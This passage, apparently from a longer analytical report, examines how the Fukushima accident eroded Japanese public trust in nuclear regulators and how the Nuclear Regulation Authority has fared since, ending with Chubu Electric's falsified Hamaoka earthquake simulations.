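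The government released SPEEDI data on March 23. The NSC also published a map estimating how the radioactive plume had spread. The NSC had worked backwards from later measurements, so nobody could have drawn the same map in the first days. But many people concluded that officials had the map from the start and had ignored or hidden it. The commission says this misunderstanding added to public distrust.

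The government still bears some blame. A forecast that can't predict the size of a dose may still predict which way the wind will carry the radiation, and that could have helped a family in Namie choose a road. A contractor who worked at the plant told the commission that TEPCO had an internal forecast based on wind direction, and that nobody passed it on to the surrounding area. The government also had less excuse after March 23, when the data showed high radiation in some places within 30 kilometres of the plant. It took about another month to evacuate the people there.

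The public would probably have lost less trust if officials had published the rough forecasts at once and explained their limits. Some people would have fled in the wrong direction, and officials would have had to answer for that. But they had to defend themselves anyway, against the more damaging charge that they had known and said nothing.

### The planted questions

In July 2011 the industry ministry asked six power companies whether they had tried to steer public forums they had held on nuclear power. The answers, published on July 29, implicated NISA. Chubu Electric said the agency had approached it before a 2007 symposium on burning MOX, a fuel that mixes plutonium with uranium, at its Hamaoka plant. According to The Japan Times' *Utility says NISA sought plants to talk up MOX bid* (2011), NISA asked the company orally to draft supportive or neutral questions and give them to people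 in the audience. *Chubu Says Japan Regulator Sought to Sway Public on Atomic Power* (Inajima and Okada, 2011) reports that NISA also suggested that local residents ask the questions, and that the agency's code of conduct included "neutrality and justice".

Chubu decided against planting questions but filled seats with its own staff, according to Eco-Business' *Japan watchdog tried to plant views at nuclear forum*. Shikoku Electric admitted that NISA had asked it to bring residents to a June 2006 hearing at Ikata and get them to speak in favor of MOX fuel, according to Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Nuclear regulator asked utility to push nuclear power in public forum*. The American Nuclear Society's *Turmoil at nuclear regulatory agencies in Japan and U.S* reports that the company had sent its employees a memo asking for pro-nuclear statements. An independent panel later confirmed these two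 cases and a third, at Genkai in 2005. According to a news summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, the director of NISA's public relations office made the requests about Genkai and Ikata, so they are hard to blame on a junior official.

NISA said it wanted to keep opponents from asking all the questions. A regulator can reasonably want a balanced audience, but these meetings were supposed to explain the plan to nearby residents, and NISA asked the company with the most to gain to balance the audience. The Ikata hearing came only weeks after the "sleeping child" remark about evacuation plans, and in both cases the agency treated public worry as the problem to control.

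The information failures in March might have come from an honest but overwhelmed agency, but this scandal could not have. It also involved NISA specifically, whereas most of the earlier anger had been at TEPCO and the government as a whole.

### What the polls measured

*Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) has the best comparison of opinion before and after the accident. It uses two national surveys in which interviewers visited adults at home, 959 in January 2007 and 1,399 between July 7 and 24, 2011 (the tables list slightly fewer). In both surveys, people said how much they agreed with the statement "I feel that current rules and regulations are sufficient to control nuclear power."

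Agreement was already low at 19 per cent and fell to 9 per cent, which Poortinga and Aoyagi describe as a collapse. The bigger change was that disagreement doubled, from 30 to 60 per cent, while the share with no clear view fell from 52 to 31 per cent. On balance, more of the new distrust came from people who had had no clear view than from people who had trusted the rules. Even before the accident, confidence was lower than in Britain, where 32 per cent had agreed with the same statement in 2005. Poortinga and Aoyagi put this down to Japan's earlier nuclear accidents, such as the one at Tokaimura that killed two workers. The Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation (2016) likewise notes that people were already suspicious of TEPCO, and that the company did little during the crisis to change their minds.

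The disaster psychologist Hirotada Hirose (not the Hirose who had run NISA) surveyed 1,200 people at 200 places around Japan in September 2010, June 2011, March 2012 and March 2013. He asked them to choose, from a list, the one source of information about disasters that they trusted least. ERIA, an economic research institute in Jakarta, reports the results in *Public View of Nuclear Energy Today* (2019). The share who chose the government rose from 22.7 per cent before the accident to 59.2 per cent three months after it, then fell to 46.1 per cent in 2012 and 32.7 per cent in 2013.

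Because people could choose only one source, these figures show how the government ranked against television stations, local authorities and others, not how many people distrusted it outright. Hardly anyone named local authorities as the least trusted source in any of the four surveys, but the share who named them as the most trusted fell by half between September 2010 and March 2012.

Fuji Television asked about trust more directly in a telephone poll of voters on May 28 and 29, 2011, which got 1,000 responses. The Associated Press, which did not quote the question, reported that 81 per cent said they did not trust government information about the nuclear crisis. There is no earlier figure for comparison because the question was about the crisis itself.

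Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012) reports telephone interviews with 700 adults between March 20 and April 12, 2012. Eighty per cent disapproved of the government's response to the situation at Fukushima Daiichi, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. Only 12 per cent thought the national government was a good influence on how things were going in Japan, compared with 50 per cent in 2007. The accident can't be the only cause of that fall, because the second question covers everything a government does and 93 per cent of respondents thought the economy was in bad shape.

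Between March 15 and April 11, 2012, the Diet commission wrote to 21,000 randomly chosen households from the evacuation zones for a survey, and 10,633 replied. The printed questions covered matters such as when people had heard of the accident, who had told them to leave and how often they had moved. None was about distrust, though people often cite the survey as evidence of it. Fewer than one in ten respondents said anyone had told them before 2011 that an accident was possible.

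Some of the 8,073 people who filled in the space for comments expressed distrust. The commission sorted the comments by topic. The largest group, 1,120 people, wanted a full investigation of the causes. Another 909 wrote that the government's information and behaviour were unreliable, and 628 wrote the same of TEPCO. Assurances that the plants were safe were recalled by 482 people, and 201 complained about radiation at the places they had fled to and thought SPEEDI's results should have been released immediately. These are small shares of the total, but people were writing about whatever mattered most to them a year after losing their homes, and many asked about compensation or when they could go back. None of the topics on the commission's list concerns the regulator or foreign safety standards.

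### What caused the loss of trust

People could have been reacting to the accident itself, to the way officials handled it, to what officials concealed, or to the discovery that Japan's rules had fallen behind. That discovery came too late to cause the first big drop. Fuji Television's poll, Hirose's June survey and the national survey of July 2011 all took place more than six months before the NSC's chairman told the Diet commission that Japan's requirements were outdated. They also took place before the news about the planted questions.

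The 60 per cent who thought the rules insufficient in July 2011 probably did so because three reactors had melted down under those rules, not because they knew of the IAEA's guides. *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* (2012) describes increasingly critical reporting in newspapers and magazines in the second half of 2011, along with dozens of books about malpractice in the industry and safety failings before the accident. The public learned about lax regulation gradually, and the formal admissions of 2012 confirmed what many people already believed.

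Hirose's figures don't show opinion hardening after those admissions, though it may have. Fewer people named the government as their least trusted source in March 2012, a month after the chairman's testimony, than in June 2011, and fewer still did in March 2013, after the Diet commission had published its report. This is weak evidence, because the question was about information in disasters and a different party had taken office in December 2012. Still, if the lagging rules were the main cause of the loss of trust, we would need to explain why this measure improved as evidence about those rules came out.

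The accident itself must account for much of the lost trust. It frightened people, and they would have blamed somebody even if every announcement had been prompt and accurate. *Periodical Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, by Shinoda, Tsuchida and Kimura, found that among 500 adults living near central Tokyo, the share who felt at least somewhat anxious about nuclear power rose from about 50 per cent in January 2011 to 71 per cent a year later.

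But fear of the accident was probably not the whole explanation, because opinion would then have changed most at the start and recovered as the fear wore off. Instead, opposition to nuclear power grew over several months. In April 2011 the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found 41 per cent of people in favour of reducing or abolishing it, compared with 28 per cent in 2007. Kitada (2013), who analysed 30 years of Japanese polls, found that the figure reached 70 per cent only four to six months after the accident. Pew's surveys are stronger evidence because they covered both fear and views of the government. Between spring 2011 and spring 2012, the share of people worried that they or their family had been exposed to radiation fell from 59 to 52 per cent, while disapproval of the government's response at the plant rose by 11 points.

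People did not turn against the state in general either. Pew found that 89 per cent considered the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, a good influence, up from 67 per cent in 2007. The troops had helped with the rescue work after the earthquake and tsunami, and in 2011 nearly everyone thought they had done it well. The public evidently judged institutions by how they had performed, which suggests that the handling of the accident contributed to the loss of trust.

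Poor handling is much harder to separate from concealment. An evacuee who hears about the accident twelve hours late cannot know whether officials were confused or were keeping quiet, and "I don't trust government information" is a sensible response to either. With SPEEDI, people mistook a largely technical failure for a cover-up. There was a real ban on releasing information about Unit 3, but the public learned of it too late for it to affect the 2011 polls. The concealment that damaged trust that year was therefore largely suspected, rightly or wrongly, rather than known.

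The public tended to suspect the worst of the authorities. Takahashi (2024) observes in *The improvised expert* that the popular terms of abuse after the accident were all about corruption. Critics spoke of a "nuclear village" of politicians, officials, utilities, academics and journalists who did one another favours, and called scholars who supported the government "academic flunkies". In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's terms, these critics were attacking the authorities' intent more than their competence. Slogans are a poor guide to what the average person thought, but reporters showed the same suspicion at press conferences. In October 2011 Yasuhiro Sonoda, a member of parliament who spoke for the Cabinet Office, insisted that decontaminated water from the plant was safe enough to put in one's mouth. When reporters challenged him to do it, he drank a glass in front of the cameras with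 a shaking hand. He said that drinking it proved nothing about safety and that publishing data would be better.

A study of the region suggests that this suspicion also made later reassurance less effective. Tsujikawa, Tsuchida and Shiotani (2016), in *Changes in the Factors Influencing Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power Generation*, surveyed residents of Aomori, Miyagi and Fukushima prefectures online in November 2009 and October 2011. Trust in the bodies managing nuclear power had a stronger influence on how risky people thought it was after the accident than before. Because each survey measured trust and perceived risk at the same time, some of the influence could run the other way, and people who had become frightened of nuclear power may have lost trust in those who ran it. Either way, trust and perceived risk had become more closely linked, and a better safety case from a distrusted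 agency would not have calmed many people.

The most plausible explanation is that the accident made a largely indifferent public pay attention, and that late and partial information then turned much of that attention into distrust. The planted questions probably made the public trust NISA even less, since they supported the suspicion that it sided with the industry. The polls don't show this directly, because they asked about the government, the power company or the rules, and not about NISA. Shinoda and colleagues did include a statement about trust, but it concerned the people who generate nuclear power, not the people who were supposed to supervise them.

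The public may not have had a separate opinion of NISA, which was part of METI and one of several bodies that spoke for the government during the accident. If so, NISA would have lost trust along with the government whatever its own conduct, which is a risk for any regulator inside a ministry. To test this, pollsters would have had to ask about NISA by name in June 2011 and again in August, before and after the news about the planted questions.

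## The Nuclear Regulation Authority, created in 2012 to restore trust

Japan replaced NISA rather than trying to repair its reputation. In June 2012 the Diet passed a law abolishing NISA and the NSC, and on September 19 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission with its own secretariat, took over their work. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan for 6th Review Meeting* (2013), the NRA told other governments that a lack of "genuine regulatory independence" had contributed to the disaster. It hoped independent and open decisions would help rebuild trust.

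The Diet commission published its criteria for a new regulator about two weeks after the law passed. It wanted a body independent of the power companies and of the ministry promoting nuclear power, open about how it reached decisions and who made them, and staffed by experts committed to the job. It also wanted this one body to be in charge of everything, so that it could act quickly in an emergency, and to keep improving its rules and organisation as knowledge advanced. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, no other inquiry into the accident proposed criteria this specific.

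### Independence on paper

The NRA has a much stronger legal position than NISA had. Like the Japan Fair Trade Commission, it makes decisions in its own name and without instructions from a minister. The prime minister appoints the chairman and four commissioners for five years, with the Diet's consent, and may reappoint them. Katsuta and Suzuki, in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, add that candidates must declare any donations from nuclear businesses and cannot have worked for such a business in the previous three years. The first five commissioners started work five months before the Diet gave its consent.

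The NRA is still attached to the Ministry of the Environment. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation complained that the minister controls appointments, but the NRA reported in 2013 that its own chairman appoints and dismisses the secretariat's staff. The NRA is probably right about the law, since it was describing its own statute. The NRA's budget, 57.3 billion yen in 2013, goes through the same government process as any department's. In France and the United States, the legislature reviews the regulator's budget, and the regulator then decides how to spend it.

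The law also has a "no-return rule", which forbids staff to move from the NRA back to ministries that promote nuclear power. This addressed one of NISA's main weaknesses, that its officials' careers depended on METI. But the new secretariat needed people who understood reactors, and most of those in government already worked for the old agencies, so for the first five years the law allowed returns on "unavoidable grounds". The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group opposed to nuclear power, complained in *What are the Problems with the Nuclear Regulation Authority's New Safety Standards?* (2013) that the vast majority of the secretariat's staff had come from NISA.

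The rule can stop officials from counting on a future job at METI, but it can't change where they learned the work or whom they know. In July 2022, ten years after the reform, former METI officials held all three of the secretariat's top posts.

### Expertise, openness and unified control

In 2013 the secretariat had 527 staff. In March 2014 it absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, the support body of about 400 people whose inspectors had copied the companies' checklist. The merger let the NRA do more of the technical work itself, but it also brought in many people who had come from the industry. The NRA trained its inspectors on plant simulators and sent some of them to the American regulator.

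In 2016, IAEA peer reviewers questioned the competence of the NRA's inspectors and pointed out that Japanese law did not assure them free access to nuclear plants. NISA had never hosted the follow-up to its 2007 review, but the NRA hosted one in January 2020, and the visiting experts found that inspectors were now getting appropriate training. A senior TEPCO official told the Sasakawa Peace Foundation that the inspectors had become much quicker to see what could go wrong with a piece of equipment, and that the company had to improve its own inspectors to keep up. The official was describing a regulator that had become harder to satisfy, so the praise is less suspect than praise from a regulated company usually is.

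The NRA is also far more open than NISA was. It streams its meetings and normally posts the minutes of commission meetings the next day, and its chairman holds a press conference every week. When commissioners or staff meet a company they regulate, the NRA publishes an outline of the meeting with the names of those present. These rules did not, however, cover meetings with other ministries.

The NRA took over nuclear safety, security, radiation monitoring and the safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, which several bodies had shared. The main exception to this unified control is evacuation. The NRA writes the guidelines, but each municipality within 30 kilometres of a plant writes its own plan, with help from about 50 officials in the Cabinet Office. The NRA doesn't assess the plans or review the drills, whereas the US nuclear regulator does review evacuation plans. This is a strange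 omission, because Japan had seen in 2011 what happens when nobody has tested a plan properly.

### The 2013 rules

New rules for power reactors took effect on July 8, 2013, and closed many of the gaps that had opened under NISA and the NSC. The rules made preparing for severe accidents a legal duty. Operators had to allow for tornadoes and forest fires, strengthen their power supplies, build defences against tsunamis and find ways to cool a core that had already melted. They also needed a backup facility, at least 100 metres from the main building, with a second control room where staff could control the reactor after a terrorist attack or a deliberate plane crash.

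The biggest change was backfitting, which meant the rules applied to every existing reactor. None could restart without passing a review. By the end of January 2017, ten reactors had passed and five of those had restarted. Katsuta and Suzuki cite a newspaper survey that put the companies' safety costs at about $33 billion by July 2016. The owners had decided to scrap six reactors, since older and smaller ones could not earn back the cost of the work.

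CNIC objected to the way the NRA wrote the rules. The law gave the NRA about ten months to write them, though commissioner Toyoshi Fuketa said the work would normally take five years. The public had three weeks to comment on an outline, then 30 days for 27 documents totaling more than 3,000 pages. CNIC also complained that the NRA had consulted the power companies but not experts critical of nuclear power. The NRA pointed out that it had asked for comments twice, the first time before there was a draft, and that it had met members of the accident inquiries and specialists from non-profit groups.

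The NRA's hurry is understandable, because its predecessors had failed for decades to revise a guide. The short comment period is harder to defend, because hardly anyone without a paid staff can read 3,000 pages of engineering rules in a month.

### The deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities

Because the anti-terrorism facilities were a backup and would take time to build, the NRA gave the companies until July 2018 to finish them. In January 2016 it extended the deadline to five years from the approval of each reactor's construction plan. In 2019, less than a year before the first of the new deadlines, one company after another asked for more time.

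The NRA refused. It said a major lesson of the Fukushima accident was that TEPCO had lacked the sense of responsibility to keep improving safety. It added that needless postponements would weaken efforts to improve safety, and that it could not overlook reactors that broke the rules. Kyushu Electric shut down its two reactors at Sendai in March and May 2020, and Kansai Electric shut down Takahama 4 that October. Shikoku Electric had to delay restarting Ikata 3 by about a year.

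The closures lost the companies money and took away electricity that the country sometimes needed. During a cold spell in January 2021, demand in Kansai Electric's area reached 99 per cent of capacity, partly because reactors were idle. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation blames the companies for estimating the work too optimistically, but thinks the NRA could have avoided some of the trouble by discussing building times with them in public before setting the deadline. The refusal is still good evidence that the NRA was independent in practice, because it closed reactors over a delay of months, whereas NISA had let TEPCO put off its earthquake re-check for more than six years.

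Seven years later, on August 26, 2026, the authority gave way and decided to count the five years from the start of commercial operation instead of from the approval of the plan. Kyodo News (August 2026) described the change as a de facto relaxation of the rules. Onagawa 2, in Miyagi prefecture, had been due to stop in December 2026 because its facility would not be ready, but it can now run until December 2029. According to InfoQuest (August 2026), a Thai news agency drawing on Kyodo's reporting, the deadline for TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 moved from September 2029 to April 2031, and the one for Shimane 2 from August 2028 to January 2030. The change applies only to reactors whose old deadline had not passed.

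People who commented on the draft objected that the facilities should be ready before a reactor starts, and that the NRA was giving in to the power companies. The best argument for the change is that the old deadline was unrealistic. Twelve reactors had completed facilities by August 2026, but only Ohi 4's was finished on time. But the deadline had also moved in 2016, so the companies had some reason to expect it might move again. The new starting point also lets any reactor operate for five years without the facility, however long its owner has already had to build one.

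The NRA published a draft of this change and held a public consultation. That openness is an improvement on NISA, though the operators still got the extra time. On November 26, three months after the decision, TEPCO announced a revised construction schedule for the facilities at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (November 2026), parts of the concrete had come out uneven.

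### The limit on reactor lifetimes

In 2012 the Diet limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years, and put the limit in the safety law that the NRA enforces. In 2022 the government wanted to use reactors for longer, so METI proposed to move the limit into the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers, and to stop counting time that a reactor had spent shut down for safety reviews or because of court orders. A reactor could then run more than 60 years after it first started.

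On February 13, 2023, the commissioners voted four to one for new safety rules to accompany this change. The chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said that how long Japan uses its reactors is a question of energy policy, and that the NRA's job is to check whether an ageing reactor is safe. Under the new system, the NRA checks each reactor after 30 years of operation and at least once every ten years after that.

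Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against the change. He argued that no new scientific finding required it and that it would not make reactors safer. He also pointed out that the longer a strict review kept a reactor closed, the older that reactor could be when it was retired. Another commissioner, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, voted in favour but complained that the commission had been working to a deadline set by others. The Diet passed the law that May.

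Yamanaka's position is more reasonable than it may look. Reactors don't change in any particular way at 40 years, and regular reviews may catch problems that a fixed limit would miss. But reviewers can only look for kinds of ageing they know about, and a fixed limit gives some protection against the others. Concrete and cables also keep ageing while a reactor is closed, which supports Ishiwatari's second objection.

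The way the decision came about is harder to defend. In December 2022 an anti-nuclear group published leaked documents about contacts between the NRA's secretariat and METI's energy agency. The secretariat then admitted that its staff had met the agency's officials seven times about the change before the commissioners first discussed it in public that October. It said the two sides had only exchanged information and had settled nothing in advance. This may be true, since officials need to know what a bill will contain to write the rules that go with it. But nobody outside could check, because the NRA's openness rules did not cover such meetings. Early in 2023 the NRA extended the rules to meetings with the ministries that promote nuclear power.

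The reformers had worried mostly about private dealings with the utilities, but an official who wants to please a ministry can do as much harm as one who wants to please a utility.

### The rejection of Tsuruga 2

On November 13, 2024, the NRA turned down a reactor for the first time under the 2013 rules. Japan Atomic Power, owned mainly by the big utilities, had applied to restart unit 2 of its Tsuruga plant. The rules do not allow a reactor's most important buildings to stand on a fault that could move. In practice, this usually means a fault that may have moved in the last 120,000 to 130,000 years.

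Japan Atomic Power argued that a fault near the reactor was not active and did not run beneath it. The NRA concluded that the company had not established either claim. The company disagreed, and said it would collect more evidence and apply again. The NRA had already interrupted the review twice over problems with the company's data. In 2020 it found that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples without telling anyone.

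The decision depended on who bore the burden of proof. Geologists could not prove that the fault was dangerous, and before 2011 that uncertainty would probably have helped the company. The Diet commission had wanted TEPCO to act on any risk it could not rule out, and the NRA applied much the same principle to a whole reactor. This is stronger evidence of independence than the 2019 refusal, because the anti-terrorism deadlines closed reactors only until the building work was done.

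The decision was also slow, with the formal rejection coming eleven years after an NRA expert panel judged in 2013 that there was an active fault under the reactor. The altered descriptions may also have made it easier to refuse, by giving the NRA a reason to distrust the company as well as the site. The NRA still depended on samples that the company had drilled and described. Chubu Electric also exploited this kind of dependence in its deception over the Hamaoka plant.

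### Too close to the government, or too isolated

Some critics think the NRA has kept too far away from the companies. The political scientist Kazuto Suzuki, who chaired a private inquiry into what Japan had learned in the ten years after the accident, argues in *Creating the "shape of this country"* that the NRA's independence turned into isolation. He cites Tsuyoshi Shiina, who had worked for the Diet commission and compared Japanese regulation with American. Shiina said that the NRA sets the companies "homework", and that everyone treats a plant as safe once the company has handed it in. He said American rules set a goal and let the company work out how to reach it.

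Suzuki thinks homework of this kind creates a new safety myth. The companies have little reason to do more than the NRA asks, and the NRA has to foresee everything that could go wrong. A TEPCO executive told the inquiry that once a company has met a requirement, neither it nor the NRA sees any need to go further. George Apostolakis, a former American nuclear commissioner, said the NRA had to prove its independence, "so they isolated themselves". He also said its costly demands were killing the industry. The leader of the IAEA's 2020 mission encouraged the NRA to communicate more with the industry, as long as this did not compromise its independence.

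Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, replied that private talks with the companies would have made the public suspicious. He thought people would notice if the companies said anything odd when arguing in public. Suzuki answers that a company nobody trusts can hardly ask in public for a cheaper way to meet a rule. That is true, but that difficulty may also be useful, since the utilities had often got what they wanted from NISA in private. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's suggestion of more technical discussion, held in public, seems better than either silence or private talks. It might have produced a realistic deadline for the anti-terrorism facilities from the start.

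Suzuki would go further and have the NRA copy Japan's financial regulator, which discusses with banks how their business is likely to develop. The NRA would then take an interest in the power companies' plans and the country's energy needs, which might make it harder for the NRA to close a reactor in a cold winter.

CNIC made almost the opposite complaint about the same rules, saying they set no definite standards and left each company to choose its own protective measures. The two criticisms can't both be right about the rules as a whole. The rules require a second control room in detail but let companies decide how to meet other requirements, so each critic may have generalised from the part they liked least.

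The NRA could be both too isolated and too close to the government, because a regulator can keep companies at a distance while its officials stay on easy terms with other officials. Suzuki makes both criticisms. He cites press reports that commissioners and staff met in private to settle a policy on volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants before discussing it in public, and says that, if the reports are true, the old system had not changed. The meetings with METI in 2022 fit this pattern.

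Residents have less contact with the NRA than companies or ministries do. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that the people and local governments near a plant have no legal right to take part in regulating its safety. Power companies usually wait for local governments to agree before restarting a reactor, but only by custom. The NRA also has no role in evacuation planning, so residents have few chances to question it about the plans they would need most in an accident.

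The Diet commission had wanted a Diet committee to supervise the new regulator. The NRA reports to the Diet through the prime minister, and the lower house set up a special committee on nuclear issues in 2013. But Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the commission's former chairman, said in an undated comment on his website that he could not say the monitoring he had recommended was taking place. Katsuta and Suzuki similarly complained in 2017 that no independent organisation evaluated the NRA.

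The official inquiries did not go back to check either. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, which includes Suzuki's chapter, says that neither seemed to plan a ten-year review. Shuya Nomura, a former member of the Diet commission, told the private inquiry that the commission's members would have liked to do one but needed legal authority to meet again. More supervision by the Diet would probably have brought the contacts with METI to light sooner, but it would not necessarily have protected the lifetime limit, since the Diet itself voted to move it.

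### Whether trust returned

The longest series of polls comes from the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization (JAERO), which has surveyed opinion on nuclear power every year since 2006. In October 2020 it interviewed 1,200 people aged 15 to 79. Of these, 21.3 per cent thought it would be possible to keep nuclear plants safe in future, 29.7 per cent thought it would not, and about half took neither side. Only 10.7 per cent thought that proper emergency plans were in place for the areas around the plants, and 32.8 per cent thought they were not. In a newspaper survey in Fukui prefecture, which has more reactors than any other, over 60 per cent of people doubted that the evacuation plan would work. People were therefore most sceptical about emergency planning, which the NRA does not check.

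A later JAERO survey looks better for nuclear power. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reports that 18.3 per cent of people wanted Japan to increase nuclear power or keep it at the level before the accident. Another 39.8 per cent wanted to use it for the time being but gradually reduce it. JAIF counts both groups as having a positive attitude, for a total of 58.1 per cent, which is generous because the second group wanted less nuclear power. Most respondents also favoured restarting reactors, and some of them gave compliance with the new rules as a reason. This is the closest thing to approval of the NRA's work in the survey, although people also mentioned a stable power supply and climate change, which have nothing to do with the regulator.

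In the same survey, 33.1 per cent did not know whether Japan should have more or less nuclear power, the highest share JAERO had ever recorded and up 12.5 points from ten years earlier. A third of them, or about 11 per cent of everyone surveyed, said they were unsure what information they could trust. The swing in opinion after the accident showed that the NRA can't count on the support of people who have no clear view if something goes wrong.

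None of these questions mentions the NRA, so the answers can't show whether people trust it more than they trusted NISA. People may accept nuclear power because electricity is expensive but have a low opinion of the regulator, or they may admire a strict regulator and still want the reactors closed.

*Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage* (Zabirova, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,558 people from three towns close to Fukushima Daiichi, who were among those who lost most in the accident. It asked directly about trust, though in a different part of the government from the regulator. The question was whether people trusted official information about a site, spanning two of the towns, where the government stores contaminated soil. In all, 57.7 per cent trusted it, but most of them chose "probably yes", and only 14.9 per cent of all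 who answered gave a plain yes. There is no earlier figure to compare, so the study can't show whether trust had recovered. Distrust was still closely linked to fear of radiation. Among people who distrusted the information, 60 per cent were worried about genetic effects, compared with 20 per cent of those who trusted it.

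## The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

On January 5, 2026, Chubu Electric, which had declined to plant NISA's questions in 2007, announced that it had used improper methods to calculate the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. Its staff had been choosing among computer simulations since 2012 at the latest, and the NRA had reviewed the results for years without noticing this.

Hamaoka, Chubu's only nuclear plant, is on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company shut it down in May 2011 at the prime minister's request. It applied in 2014 to restart unit 4 and in 2015 to restart unit 3.

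### How a utility sets the design earthquake

A utility must estimate the strongest shaking its site could plausibly suffer, known as the standard ground motion, and show that the plant can withstand it. A lower estimate can make the work of strengthening the plant cheaper and quicker, as Jiji Press points out in *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

The utility first decides which faults could cause a damaging earthquake and how deep and strong each rupture might be, then simulates the shaking. One method used for Hamaoka builds a large earthquake by adding up many small simulated ones spread over the fault. Nobody can know exactly how a fault will break, so the program chooses some details at random, such as where the waves start in each patch of the fault. Two simulations of the same earthquake therefore produce different shaking at the plant.

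In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it dealt with this by making 20 runs for each earthquake with different random numbers, averaging them, and using the run closest to the average, which it called the representative wave. Engineers need one complete record of shaking to test a design against, so they can't use the average itself. The rule is sensible, and during the review Chubu presented 225 representative waves supposedly chosen this way.

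### How Chubu chose its results

Chubu's own report of March 31, 2026 describes two ways of getting around the rule. In the first, staff ordered many sets of 20 runs, perhaps 100 sets, each with its own representative wave, and showed the NRA only the set they preferred. That set obeyed the rule. But if staff took the weakest of 100 representative waves, they reported a result that a single honest attempt would give about once in a hundred times. The company found this method in at least 105 of the 225 cases. Its contractor's reports left out the rejected runs, so the company could not reconstruct how staff had made each choice.

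The second method began in 2018, after the NRA became stricter. That May its reviewers told Chubu to include an earthquake on the A-17 fault, which was close to the plant and would rupture towards it. They also told the company to assume that earthquakes could start less than 8 kilometres below the surface, and Chubu changed the figure to 5. None of the sets then gave a suitable wave, so staff put every run into a spreadsheet (2,000 in the report's example). They looked for runs that stayed within a design curve the company had drawn up by a simpler method. They chose one of these, then filled the other 19 places in the set with runs that made it look closest to the average. Staff remembered doing this in 80 cases, though by March the company had confirmed only three from documents.

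So the NRA examined the fault carefully, and Chubu could undo the effect in a later step that the NRA did not examine.

It is still unclear how much difference this made. Chubu said in March that it did not yet know. In November the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told the Diet about a finding that the shaking had been underestimated by 10 to 20 per cent. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist lawmaker, objected that this was a single case that was neither the average nor the worst, according to Shimbun Akahata, the party's newspaper.

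### How long it went on

The practice may be older than the NRA. In August 2009 an earthquake shook Hamaoka's unit 5 several times harder than the other reactors and partly exceeded its design limits. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that Chubu then began selecting favourable data so that the government would not order more strengthening work. It had also switched to a contractor that could produce simulated waves faster. NISA approved the reactor's safety in late 2010, and it ran from February 2011 until the shutdown in May. If the source is right, Chubu deceived NISA in the same way it later deceived the NRA. The outside lawyers who later investigated for Chubu put the start at 2012 or earlier, which neither confirms nor rules out the source's account.

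In August 2018, Chubu staff in the department responsible pointed out that the review documents didn't explain how the company chose its representative waves. Others later repeated the complaint and said the documents should describe what the company really did, but nobody changed them. Chubu had just appointed an in-house expert from outside the earthquake team to check such documents, because the NRA had complained about missing evidence. But no rule required the person approving a document to check what had happened to the expert's comments. Whistleblowers raised the falsification again in 2019 and 2021, and senior management dismissed their concerns (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026).

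Managers had also made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team for the slow review, according to the Associated Press report *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*. In September 2023 the NRA broadly accepted Chubu's standard ground motion.

### The tip and the investigation

In February 2025, someone reported the falsification to the NRA through its scheme for receiving safety information about nuclear plants. Japan's reactor law lets workers report violations directly to the regulator and forbids employers from punishing them for it. The NRA has not identified the informant. The Associated Press calls the person a "whistleblower", which suggests an insider, while Jiji Press says only that the tip was external.

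According to the NRA's annual report, its secretariat then interviewed the informant in detail, consulted the committee that handles such reports, and began meeting Chubu in May. After the first meeting, Chubu's president heard that the company could answer the questions on technical grounds. At the fourth meeting, on October 30, the secretariat asked to see the originals of the contractor's reports and of Chubu's instructions to the contractor. Less than four weeks later, the department told Chubu's compliance office that it could not reasonably explain what the reports showed. Chubu admitted the misconduct to the NRA on December 18.

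These were mostly old documents, and the NRA could have asked for them at any time during the review. It presumably learned where to look from the tip.

Jiji Press reports in *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) that Chubu continued the fraud during the investigation, after its meetings with the NRA began, affecting 69 of the 225 sets of data. Kyodo adds that the NRA learned of this, too, from an outside source. Chubu's March report lists each of its meetings with the NRA but leaves this out.

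On January 14, 2026, the NRA ordered Chubu to explain itself and stopped reviewing the two reactors, because it could no longer trust the documents. It also shelved other Hamaoka applications that would not directly reduce risk. Its inspectors entered the company's headquarters in Nagoya on January 26 to go through records and interview staff.

On September 14, the outside lawyers reported improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The same day, Chubu said it would withdraw both applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations, though the lawyers had not linked either of them directly to the manipulation. Yamanaka had spoken of rejecting the reactors, but Chubu, which intends to apply again, withdrew before the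 NRA had to decide.

On November 26, Chubu submitted an improvement plan to METI, which still oversees the utilities' business. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company announced action against seven former executives. Chubu asked the former chairman, who was president during the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay.

### What the NRA could have checked

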